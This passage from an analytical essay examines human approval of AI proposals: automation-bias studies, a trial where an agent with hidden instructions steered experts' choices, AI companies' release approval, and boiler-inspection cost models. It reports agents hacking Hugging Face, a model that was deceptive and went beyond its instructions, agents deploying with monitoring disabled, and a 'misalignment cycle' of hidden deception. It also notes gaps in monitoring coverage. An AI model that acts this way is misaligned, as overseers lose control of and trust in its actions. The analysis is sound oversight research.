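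Combining people and machines can also save time. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports on a randomised trial with 1,559 judges, roughly half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 courts. Some received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that searches about 129,000 rulings and laws and answers questions with citations. The control group took a general training course without access to the tool. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT resolved 1,848 more cases a year per district. With 2.26 million cases pending, this benefits people who have waited years for a verdict, but a count of resolved cases doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

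### Approving what a machine proposes

An official who reviews a program's proposals usually sees its answer before forming their own, and may accept that answer even when it is wrong. This tendency is called *automation bias*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

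Computer assistance sometimes reduces the accuracy of skilled people more than that of others. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older experiment in which 50 professionals read scans with and without a computer's help. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with it. They may have relaxed when the computer marked nothing.

The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices of houses and had people estimate what the houses were worth. Experienced estate agents followed the altered prices as closely as students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it. An official who sincerely says she reached her own view may therefore be mistaken.

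Long use of automation may also erode people's skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". Users who must approve an agent's every step soon stop reading what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice and become less able to notice when something is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the better a machine is, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers use people's feedback to train later models, so careless approvals could teach those models to do bad work.

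Mitchell and colleagues argue a position and review other people's research rather than reporting their own experiment, and some of the evidence consists of users' accounts of being bored. There is better evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres began using AI for some patients, and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients or workload may also have changed, but a drop of that size deserves attention from any inspectorate that plans to keep people in reserve. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include deliberate pauses before important approvals, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice without the machine.

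In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested expert judgement on questions that had no single right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an AI agent does the calculations while the experts using it make the decisions that matter. The trial tested that assumption with 50 professionals who specialise in working out causes from data. Each worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to advise a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service had raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

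The analysts faced four choices, each between two defensible options. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield for the money spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026). The analysts did not know about the coin toss.

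Analysts in the trial chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon that side when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Research experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

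A coin toss also decided which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a smaller effect, roughly 20 points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 50. Yet the agent's randomly assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the outcome largely through the earlier, more technical choices. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy feared the same kind of influence from contractors, whose preparatory work may leave the official with little to decide.

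More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. If a cooperative member had asked one of these analysts for her reasons, she could have given some good ones, but they would have been the agent's. She would probably have given the opposite reasons just as confidently if the coin had landed the other way.

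It is less clear that the analysts did anything wrong. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not rubber-stamping. A persuasive human colleague might have had a similar effect. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were convinced or merely went along. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the main effect is far too large for that to matter much.

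The analysts also did better work with the agent than others did without it. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the typical analyst took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without it. This comparison may be less reliable than the main result, which was based on coin tosses. Even so, a cooperative that wanted a sound report would have been unwise to ban the agent.

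The influence would be more worrying if every office used the same model, because the analysts would then appear to agree independently. Proposed remedies include having agents present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough by itself, since the analysts often gave up positions they had already taken.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the trial as a reason to test the people who approve AI agents' proposals. The report, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the staff reject. Other fields already run similar tests. The US airport security agency adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the examiners already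 know. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the human reviewers who back up AI companies' automated monitors.

They warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the test results would probably be better than everyday performance. Tests with planted flaws would also fail to detect the kind of influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues found, since a preference between two defensible options is not a flaw. To detect it, a company would have to give the same decision to several officials and have the agent argue for one option with some of them and for the other option with the rest.

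### Whether people accept automated decisions

People may resist a decision even when it is accurate. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, reports that people generally see algorithms' decisions as less legitimate than human ones. He adds that including a person may make a system seem more legitimate even if its decisions get worse as a result.

He cites an experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, which asked several hundred Germans about ways of setting the EU's budget. Respondents tended to see a system in which AI decided alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and its results about as highly when AI made proposals and politicians decided as when politicians did everything, although they thought ordinary people had less of a say when AI was involved.

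An agency could exploit this by adding an official whose only job is to click "approve". If people accept the arrangement because they believe she forms her own judgement, they are mistaken, and they would probably stop accepting it if a newspaper reported how quickly she approves proposals.

Araujo, Helberger, Kruikemeier and colleagues (2020), in *In AI we trust?*, surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands about decisions in areas such as health and justice. Respondents worried about automated decisions in general, but when they considered particular decisions, they often rated AI at least as highly as human experts.

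In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) examined why people prefer human judges. In two experiments, Americans read about legal cases decided by either a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the procedure was. They rated the human judge as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to understand. An AI judge that offered a hearing and clearer decisions could seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

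The human judge's advantage came largely from participants' belief that a person would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly. These objections to automated judges are instrumental, and results like those from *Silicon Formalism* might rebut them. However, the participants were reading about other people's cases, and a litigant who has just lost a case decided by a program may feel differently.

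## Who approves deployment at AI companies

An AI company's decision to release a model has at least five steps: testing the model, summarising the results, recommending what to do, accepting the remaining risk and authorising the release. A different person or program may carry out each step.

Testing and summarising are separable under the substitution test. A deployment sign-off consists of accepting the risk and authorising the release, and a company's rules can reserve it for a particular person. A recommendation is not itself a decision, but like a contractor's draft, it may leave the person signing off with little to add.

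### From test results to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI runs automated tests on a model before releasing it. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have a dangerous ability. If doubts remain, people can investigate further, for example by having experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

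AI agents now do some of the testing of new models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents at the leading companies create test data and simulated environments, then filter, summarise and analyse the results. Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams may rely on a model's help "for tasks that affect evaluation integrity".

At OpenAI, the results go into two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The framework does not specify who writes these reports, so an agent could draft both. Google DeepMind sets out its evidence in safety cases, and Anthropic publishes risk reports.

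OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the two reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The board can reverse the decision.

The Safety Advisory Group has little power of its own. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. Under the framework, it cannot "filibuster". The group therefore lacks independence of control, as Boeing's engineers did when they acted for the regulator. Replacing its members with a program would not change this, because the same leadership would presumably choose the program.

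The final decision leaves a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable by considering the likelihood and size of the harm and adding a safety margin. Test scores inform the decision but do not determine it, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous ability because it could not rule this out. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, so that someone can later check for those conditions.

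The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A program could estimate the added risk, but deciding whether to follow a competitor requires the kind of discretionary moral judgement that Miller thinks only people can exercise.

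The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to make the final decision together and share it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but Pistillo and colleagues cite the July 2026 version as evidence that people still make such decisions. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required an internal governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous level of ability. Such a body may decide as carefully as a chief executive, but outsiders have more difficulty knowing which of its members accepted the risk.

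So all three companies leave the final decision to people, but only under rules the companies wrote themselves. If a future chief executive of OpenAI wanted an AI agent to authorise releases, the company could amend its framework by much the same procedure it uses to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and the leadership would decide, although the board could reverse the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was already revising the framework after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

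### A delayed release and a refused one

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had found that the model's ability to attack computer systems might reach "Critical", the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model had reached this level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

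The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released GPT-6 Astra within days of the announcement. Constantin reports that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and one of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive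 Than Predecessor'*).

This decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons, so its approval process is not always a formality. It is weaker evidence that a person had to make the decision, because a simple program that rejected any model scoring worse than its predecessor on a safety test would also have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra.

Such a program would make other mistakes, however. It would reject a model that was slightly worse on one test and much better on nine others. It would also approve a model with a dangerous new fault that none of the tests measured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults of this kind in a model trained for long tasks. When OpenAI let some staff use the model, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to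 design new tests.

By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation" before internal use. A company can use such a test to hold a model back without treating a pass as approval to release it. This makes sense if wrongly delaying a model does less harm than wrongly releasing one.

### What companies have handed to AI agents

In a report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development from people to AI agents. They divide it into three parts. In the handoff of *execution*, agents do the work, such as writing research code. In the handoff of *review*, agents check other agents' work and watch for harmful behaviour. In the handoff of *decision-making*, agents choose which questions to investigate, or authorise consequential steps such as an expensive training run or the release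 of a model.

Execution is the most automated part of AI development. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a general request, while people supervise it, correct it and approve what it produces.

Companies have also automated most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring programs flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity each week, which is one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before people see them, so the 50 are not a random sample. If the monitors and filters miss the same kind of problem, people may never see the cases that would reveal it.

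These figures are about agents' work, not release approvals. Anthropic could let Claude lead every experiment and still have its chief executive decide on every release. The figures are still relevant because agents increasingly produce the evidence for those decisions, which affects how much the chief executive can know.

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% figure that companies are increasingly handing "safety assessments and deployment decisions" to agents. In the body of the report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff. They write that people still make consequential decisions about whether to go ahead, and that companies *may soon* begin to delegate these decisions. As an early sign, they cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment but a person still chose the direction of the research.

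The body of the report is the better guide. When an agent does most of a task and a person approves the result, the agent has not authorised anything, let alone the release of a model. Apollo has an interest in the subject. It recommends more outside scrutiny of AI companies and, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is one of the organisations that now provide it at OpenAI. But the figures about agents come from the companies themselves.

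### Three disclosures about authorisation

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how often those people override flawed proposals planted as a test, and any case in which an AI agent made one of those decisions. The companies could report this to the government in confidence or publish it.

AI companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for people however capable AI agents become. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but it has not specified which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates, including large training runs, internal and external deployment, and any weakening of the oversight of agents. If people approved only public releases, an agent could deploy a dangerous successor inside the company,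 where the successor might influence the training and testing of later models long before anyone considered releasing it.

Their examples of decisions to reserve for people also include shutting down an agent or a training run. This seems less wise. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring program flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company might do better to let a program pause a suspicious run immediately and have a person decide whether to restart it.

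The share of planted flaws that people override could be misleading on its own, because an official who rejected every proposal would score 100%. The company would also have to report how many sound proposals the same officials rejected.

Major releases are too rare for the test to give a precise result. If executives caught eight of ten planted flaws, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Someone would also have to be ready to stop the release if an executive approved a flawed proposal. The test would work better for frequent decisions, such as whether to let an agent run a larger experiment.

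A company can report that an AI agent made a decision reserved for people only if it has listed which decisions are reserved. For example, agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. If OpenAI had reserved for people any decision to weaken oversight, the public would learn from such a report that an agent had made one. Without the list, the same event could appear as another technical fault.

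These disclosures would be of little use if nobody could check them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an independent assessment of Anthropic in which most of the decisive evidence was missing from the published version. The assessors had also planned to verify how much computing power the company devoted to safety, but that check was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent assessors or government officials to examine what companies report.

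### The case for reserving decisions

An agent that authorised releases might be approving its own successor. Suppose a company's agents have a hidden tendency to deceive people. They help train the next model, write some of its tests, summarise the results and approve its release. The new model may inherit the tendency, be better at hiding it, and help build the model after that. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle".

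Tests may fail to stop the cycle. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models trained to be misaligned. A chief executive would probably not notice the difference either, but a person is unlikely to share the agents' fault and has no reason to help them hide it. A person can also delay the release when the evidence seems too good, or ask people who had no part in the work to review it.

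This argument is instrumental, so it would lose much of its force if researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden deception, or if the company could use an approving program that was truly independent of the model. The argument is also stronger for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, than for decisions such as running an experiment, where a mistake may waste a week of computing time.

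Reserving a decision also leaves a person to answer for it, as the chief inspector answers for the city's lifts.

### Approval as a bottleneck

Human approval takes time, and the delay matters more as agents speed up everything else. Pistillo and colleagues refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up only part of a process. Applied to approvals, it is:

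total time = time spent on approvals + (time spent on other work ÷ how many times faster agents make it)

Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a model, including 10 days for human approvals. If agents make the other work ten times faster, the total falls to 19 days, and approvals take up more than half of it. If agents make it a hundred times faster, the total is about 11 days, nearly all of them spent on approvals. A company racing a competitor would then have a strong reason to hand the approvals to agents as well.

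Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure describes everyday work, where an agent may need an answer many times a day. Companies release major models far less often, so a few days of human review before each release would slow them down much less than requiring a person to approve every experiment.

But the number of important approvals may grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If senior staff have to read all these documents, they will have less time for each. A company that reserves too many decisions for people may therefore get worse judgement on the most important ones.

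### Approval as a formality

A person may have the right to decide and still have little influence on the outcome. In a 1997 paper that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, a minister may have the right to reject any plan that civil servants submit but rarely do so, because only the civil servants have studied the alternatives.

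A chief executive might approve a release after reading a ten-page summary of thousands of tests. If agents designed the tests, analysed the results and wrote the summary, they may have much of the real authority over the release. The chief executive might still sincerely feel in control, as many of the analysts did in the trial where people chose their agent's preferred option 86% of the time.

Even if only a person may authorise a release, approval can still be a formality unless the company gives that person a way to learn what the agents left out of their summary. For example, staff who did not work on the model could choose some raw test results for the chief executive to read, or write the best case against release without using the summary. Either would take time, so making approval more than a formality would also make it more of a bottleneck.

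### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

Some researchers and officials would instead relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. An agent might at first need permission for every change to a program, later only for large changes, and eventually for none. Employers treat new staff in much the same way. Continuing to check an agent's every step after thousands of faultless ones would be wasteful.

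How far this can go depends on how often the agent makes the decision. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for a record without failures:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of decisions without a failure

Here "highest plausible" means the upper limit at 95% confidence. The rule assumes that decisions are independent and that future ones will resemble past ones. An agent that has approved 3,000 small experiments without a serious mistake probably fails less than once in a thousand decisions. After 20 model releases without a serious mistake, its failure rate on releases could still be as high as 15%, which is far too high for a decision that might endanger thousands of people.

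The record may also be out of date. Companies replace their models every few months, and an old version's record does not establish how the new one will behave. An agent might also behave well on small decisions, or in situations that look like tests, but differently when it has the chance to release its successor. A good record could therefore justify letting agents approve experiments long before it could justify letting them approve releases.

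A chief executive who has approved 20 releases without a disaster has no better record than the agent, and may have been lucky. These decisions are too rare for a company to determine who should make them by comparing track records.

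## Weighing the right performer against accuracy and cost

A boiler agency issues thousands of licences a year, so unlike an AI company choosing when to release a model, it can compare its inspectors' track record with a program's. Suppose the program misses fewer dangerous boilers and costs less, but some staff still want to keep the inspectors because they think it matters who issues a licence. Whether a better program should change their minds depends on which of three claims they are making.

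### Nothing, a wrong or a loss

The *nullity claim* is that a licence from the wrong performer is not a licence. The *wronging claim* is that the licence is valid, but issuing it this way wrongs somebody, such as an applicant who had a right to a human decision. The *loss claim* is that nobody is wronged, but something of value is lost, such as the public's habit of arguing about which risks to accept.

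Dorfman and Harel make the nullity claim about punishment and some wars, but only the loss claim about privatization in general. Volokh notes that the loss they describe does not necessarily rule out privatization. Someone who accepts only the loss claim can still ask how large the loss is.

Under the nullity claim, greater accuracy or lower cost cannot make up for having the wrong performer. If only a licensed inspector can certify a boiler, a program's printout is not a certificate, however accurate it is. The agency must either keep the inspectors or get the rule changed. A legislature can weigh costs and benefits when deciding whether to change the rule, but once the rule changes, the nullity claim is false. Anyone who still objects to the program must be making one of the other two claims.

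Harel's version of the nullity claim is harder to avoid, because no statute could change what punishment is. But Brennan argues in *Consequences Matter More* that a government could accept the claim and still choose private "schpunishment", because the duty to punish may be only *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. He adds in *Punishment, Schpunishment* that even if punishment matters for its own sake, we can put a price on its value.

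By the same reasoning, a town might settle for "schmertified" boilers. But while a schpunished burglar spends the same three years in a cell as a punished one, an owner with a schmertificate is not legally allowed to light her boiler. Most of a certificate's effects come from legal rules, so a legislature would have to give schmertificates the same effects. If it did, it would be hard to say what a schmertificate lacked, except perhaps the information that an inspector had looked at the boiler.

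The wronging claim allows the wrong to be weighed against benefits, but perhaps not against every kind of benefit. Someone might think that saving money could never justify denying an applicant a human decision, but that preventing deaths could. Keeping human inspectors may also wrong people. If the agency keeps them even though it knows the program would catch more dangerous boilers, the people who live beside the boilers the inspectors miss have a complaint too.

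### What it costs to keep the inspectors

The figures in this example are invented. The agency receives 10,000 applications a year, and 2% of the boilers, or 200, are dangerous. Inspectors miss 20% of the dangerous boilers and pass 40, while the program misses 5% and passes 10. A dangerous boiler that gets a licence causes an average loss of $1,000,000. The program costs $500 less per application than the inspectors, and both wrongly refuse the same number of safe boilers.

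If the agency keeps the inspectors, 30 more dangerous boilers get a licence, which costs $30 million. It also forgoes a saving of $5 million. Over 10,000 applications, that comes to $3,500 each. The general formula is:

cost of keeping the person, per application = share that is dangerous × (person's miss rate − machine's miss rate) × loss per missed danger + (person's cost − machine's cost)

With the figures above:

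0.02 × (0.20 − 0.05) × $1,000,000 + $500 = $3,500

The agency still has to decide whether to pay this price. Someone who thinks something would be lost without the inspectors should keep them only if they value it at more than $3,500 per application. Someone who values it at $1,000 should keep inspectors who miss up to 7.5% of dangerous boilers, but not those who miss 20%. Someone who thinks only lives can outweigh a wrong should ignore the $500 and weigh the wrong against the 30 boilers.

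The price also depends heavily on how many boilers are dangerous. If only two of the 10,000 were, the safety part would fall from $3,000 to $30 per application, and the dispute would be almost entirely about the $500.

A program may miss fewer dangerous boilers only because it refuses more boilers overall. Suppose it refused 3% of the safe ones and the inspectors refused 1%. Another 196 owners would then wrongly lose their licences. If each lost $50,000, the cost of keeping the inspectors would fall by $980 per application, to $2,520. For a fair comparison, the agency could adjust the program's pass mark until it refused as many safe boilers as the inspectors do, and then compare the misses. A test of a program against New York's bail judges similarly held the share of defendants in jail constant.

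Two programs with the same average can also have very different bad years. Suppose one program has a 5% chance of missing each dangerous boiler, independently. In most years it passes between 4 and 16 of them. A second program catches every dangerous boiler in 19 years out of 20. In the twentieth year, all 200 dangerous boilers have a new kind of faulty weld that the program cannot detect, so it passes them all. Both programs pass an average of ten dangerous boilers a year, so the formula gives $3,500 for each. Inspectors without this blind spot would still pass only about 40 in the bad year.

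The bad year deserves extra weight if 200 dangerous boilers at once do more harm than ten a year for twenty years. They might, because hospitals could run out of beds and the agency might have to shut thousands of boilers while it looked for the bad welds. With these figures, the loss per boiler in the bad year would have to exceed $4.5 million for the inspectors to be cheaper. That seems unlikely for boilers but is easier to imagine for AI models, since one wrong approval can affect everyone who uses the model.

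The agency could also protect itself against a blind spot without keeping all its inspectors. It could have people who don't share the blind spot re-examine one application in fifty. Even if they missed 20% of the dangerous boilers they examined, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the bad welds during the bad year. At $1,000 per re-examination, this would add an average of $20 per application. Some dangerous boilers would already be running by then, but the agency would know to look for them.

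The formula covers one activity at a time, but Dorfman and Harel worry about the whole political culture. The boiler agency, the lift agency and the food inspectorate might each reasonably decide that $3,500 is too much to pay, which could leave the country with hardly any offices where people argue about acceptable risk. Nobody knows how to divide that loss among individual licences, but a legislature could still consider it when deciding how many agencies to automate.

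### When the machine examines and a person signs

One compromise is to let the program examine every boiler and have an inspector sign the licences. If she signs whatever the program recommends, the agency gets the program's accuracy and every licence has a person's name on it. If she overrides it, experiments pairing people with more accurate machines suggest that she will make the results worse more often than better.

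She can check the program's refusals much more easily than its approvals. When the program refuses a boiler, it can identify a crack for her to go and look at. When it approves one, she can confirm that there is no dangerous fault only by examining the whole boiler again. About one in a thousand approved boilers is dangerous, so she might sign approvals for weeks without coming across one. Checking refusals protects owners from mistaken ones, but the neighbours are at risk when the program approves a dangerous boiler.

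A lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna concerns how quickly its doctors signed off on denials. Cigna's health plans required a medical director to determine whether treatment was medically necessary, and its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in bulk. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica had reported that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims a month at 1.2 seconds each, which would take 20 hours in total.

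Cigna argued that it had complied with the plans because doctors used the system. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let part of the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations were true. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions about the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

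The judge relied on the wording of the plans, so a plan that allowed software to decide might have survived this objection. The ruling still matters for the compromise, because many rules require an official to *determine* something, not merely sign. Under such a rule, if the official signs without reading, the licence may not even be valid.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a similar distinction. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, such involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it".

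The ICO applied this test to employers who used software to score job applicants. Most of these employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. In one ICO case study, a manager reads the applications that the software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job may therefore get different kinds of decision, and the rejected applicant is more likely to get an automated one.

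Suppose the inspector who signs the boiler licences can refuse them but cannot judge the program's work. Her signature preserves *authority* if the rule requires only a signature. It also preserves *standing* to some extent, because the licence still comes from an official whom the minister can direct. That might be enough for a permission, but an offender could fairly complain if the person who issued a condemnation had never read it.

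Her signature contributes much less to *moral agency*. She can weigh the danger to the neighbours, but she has not done so. It preserves only some *answerability*. The agency can dismiss her if a boiler bursts, but she can give the neighbours only the program's reasons, and it would be unfair to blame her for a fault she could not have found. As for *independence*, she may have no ties to the boiler maker and may refuse to sign if pressured, but she will miss every fault the program misses, so she adds nothing as a second check.

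Her signature, then, mainly preserves authority, which a legislature could give to the program anyway. The signature may also do harm, because people who see her name on a licence will probably assume that she looked at the boiler.

Engineers have stricter rules. In North Carolina, the licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" and to keep records showing that she controlled the work. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics opinion on the engineer who sealed AI-made designs after a cursory look, cites a definition of responsible charge that excludes anyone who only reviews documents someone else has prepared.

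These rules ensure that the person who signs can explain the work and notice when it is wrong, but they also limit what the profession can gain from AI. The main reason to use the program is to find the 30 dangerous boilers that inspectors would have missed. They could hardly rely on it for that if they had to be able to reproduce every result without it.

A better arrangement would have people sign for things they can judge. The chief inspector could sign once for the program instead of having her staff sign 10,000 licences. She can study how many planted faults it caught, what the re-examinations found and where the pass mark lies, and then accept the remaining risk. The ICO would not count this as human involvement in each decision, because it excludes work on a system's design done long before the decisions. But the ICO lets employers choose between involving people properly and applying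 the legal safeguards for automated decisions. *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reports that the ICO describes the UK's reformed rules as a "right of challenge with safeguards". Owners are better off knowing that a program refused them and that they can ask a person to look again than receiving a refusal with a meaningless signature.

### Lessons from administrative law

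If one person answers for the whole program, she needs rules about what the program may do. Nicholas Caputo suggests borrowing them from US administrative law, which governs public agencies. He compares AI systems to agencies because agencies know more about their subjects than the legislators who create them and the judges who review their decisions, and because they may drift from the purpose they were given.

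Under administrative law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A boiler program would likewise need a *limited mandate*, such as an instruction to pass boilers whose chance of bursting within a year is below one in a million. If it were told only to keep the city safe, the program would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

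Some *reserved matters* might remain entirely with people. Caputo thinks, for example, that people might have to design critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI themselves, or let AI design them only under close human instruction and oversight. He also suggests that an AI could research and propose the threshold at which an AI company must fully evaluate a model's risks, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

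This is the examine-and-sign compromise again, but it is more promising here. A company sets only a few thresholds and can spend weeks on each, so the person who signs has time to understand what she is accepting. She could also decide for herself how much risk is tolerable and leave the AI to work out which test score corresponds to it.

*Required reasons* help overseers who know less than the agency they oversee. A judge may be unable to tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but can check that the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a plausible justification it thought of later. Similarly, the chief inspector could check that the program had considered a boiler's repair history even if she could not do its calculations.

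Language models are good at producing plausible justifications, so the requirement that reasons be true is both important and hard to enforce. Caputo hopes researchers will be able to verify a model's reasons by studying its internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, and might eventually know more about why a model acted than anyone can know about why an official did. That would be an advantage over human agencies, but the chief inspector can't count on it until someone has shown that these methods work on her program.

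The last of these lessons concerns *public participation*. US agencies generally have to announce proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. Caputo values this partly because it makes rules more legitimate and partly because the people affected know things experts don't. Laundry owners might tell the agency that many of them run their boilers overnight with nobody in the building, which the accident records may not mention. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and respond to such comments. A program could easily write a thoughtful reply to each of ten thousand comments, so the test should be whether any of the comments changed the rule.

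These rules would help most with authority and answerability. They would do little to satisfy someone who thinks only a moral agent should judge a danger to people, and they would reveal a blind spot only if someone outside the agency happened to notice it.

### Where programs differ from agencies

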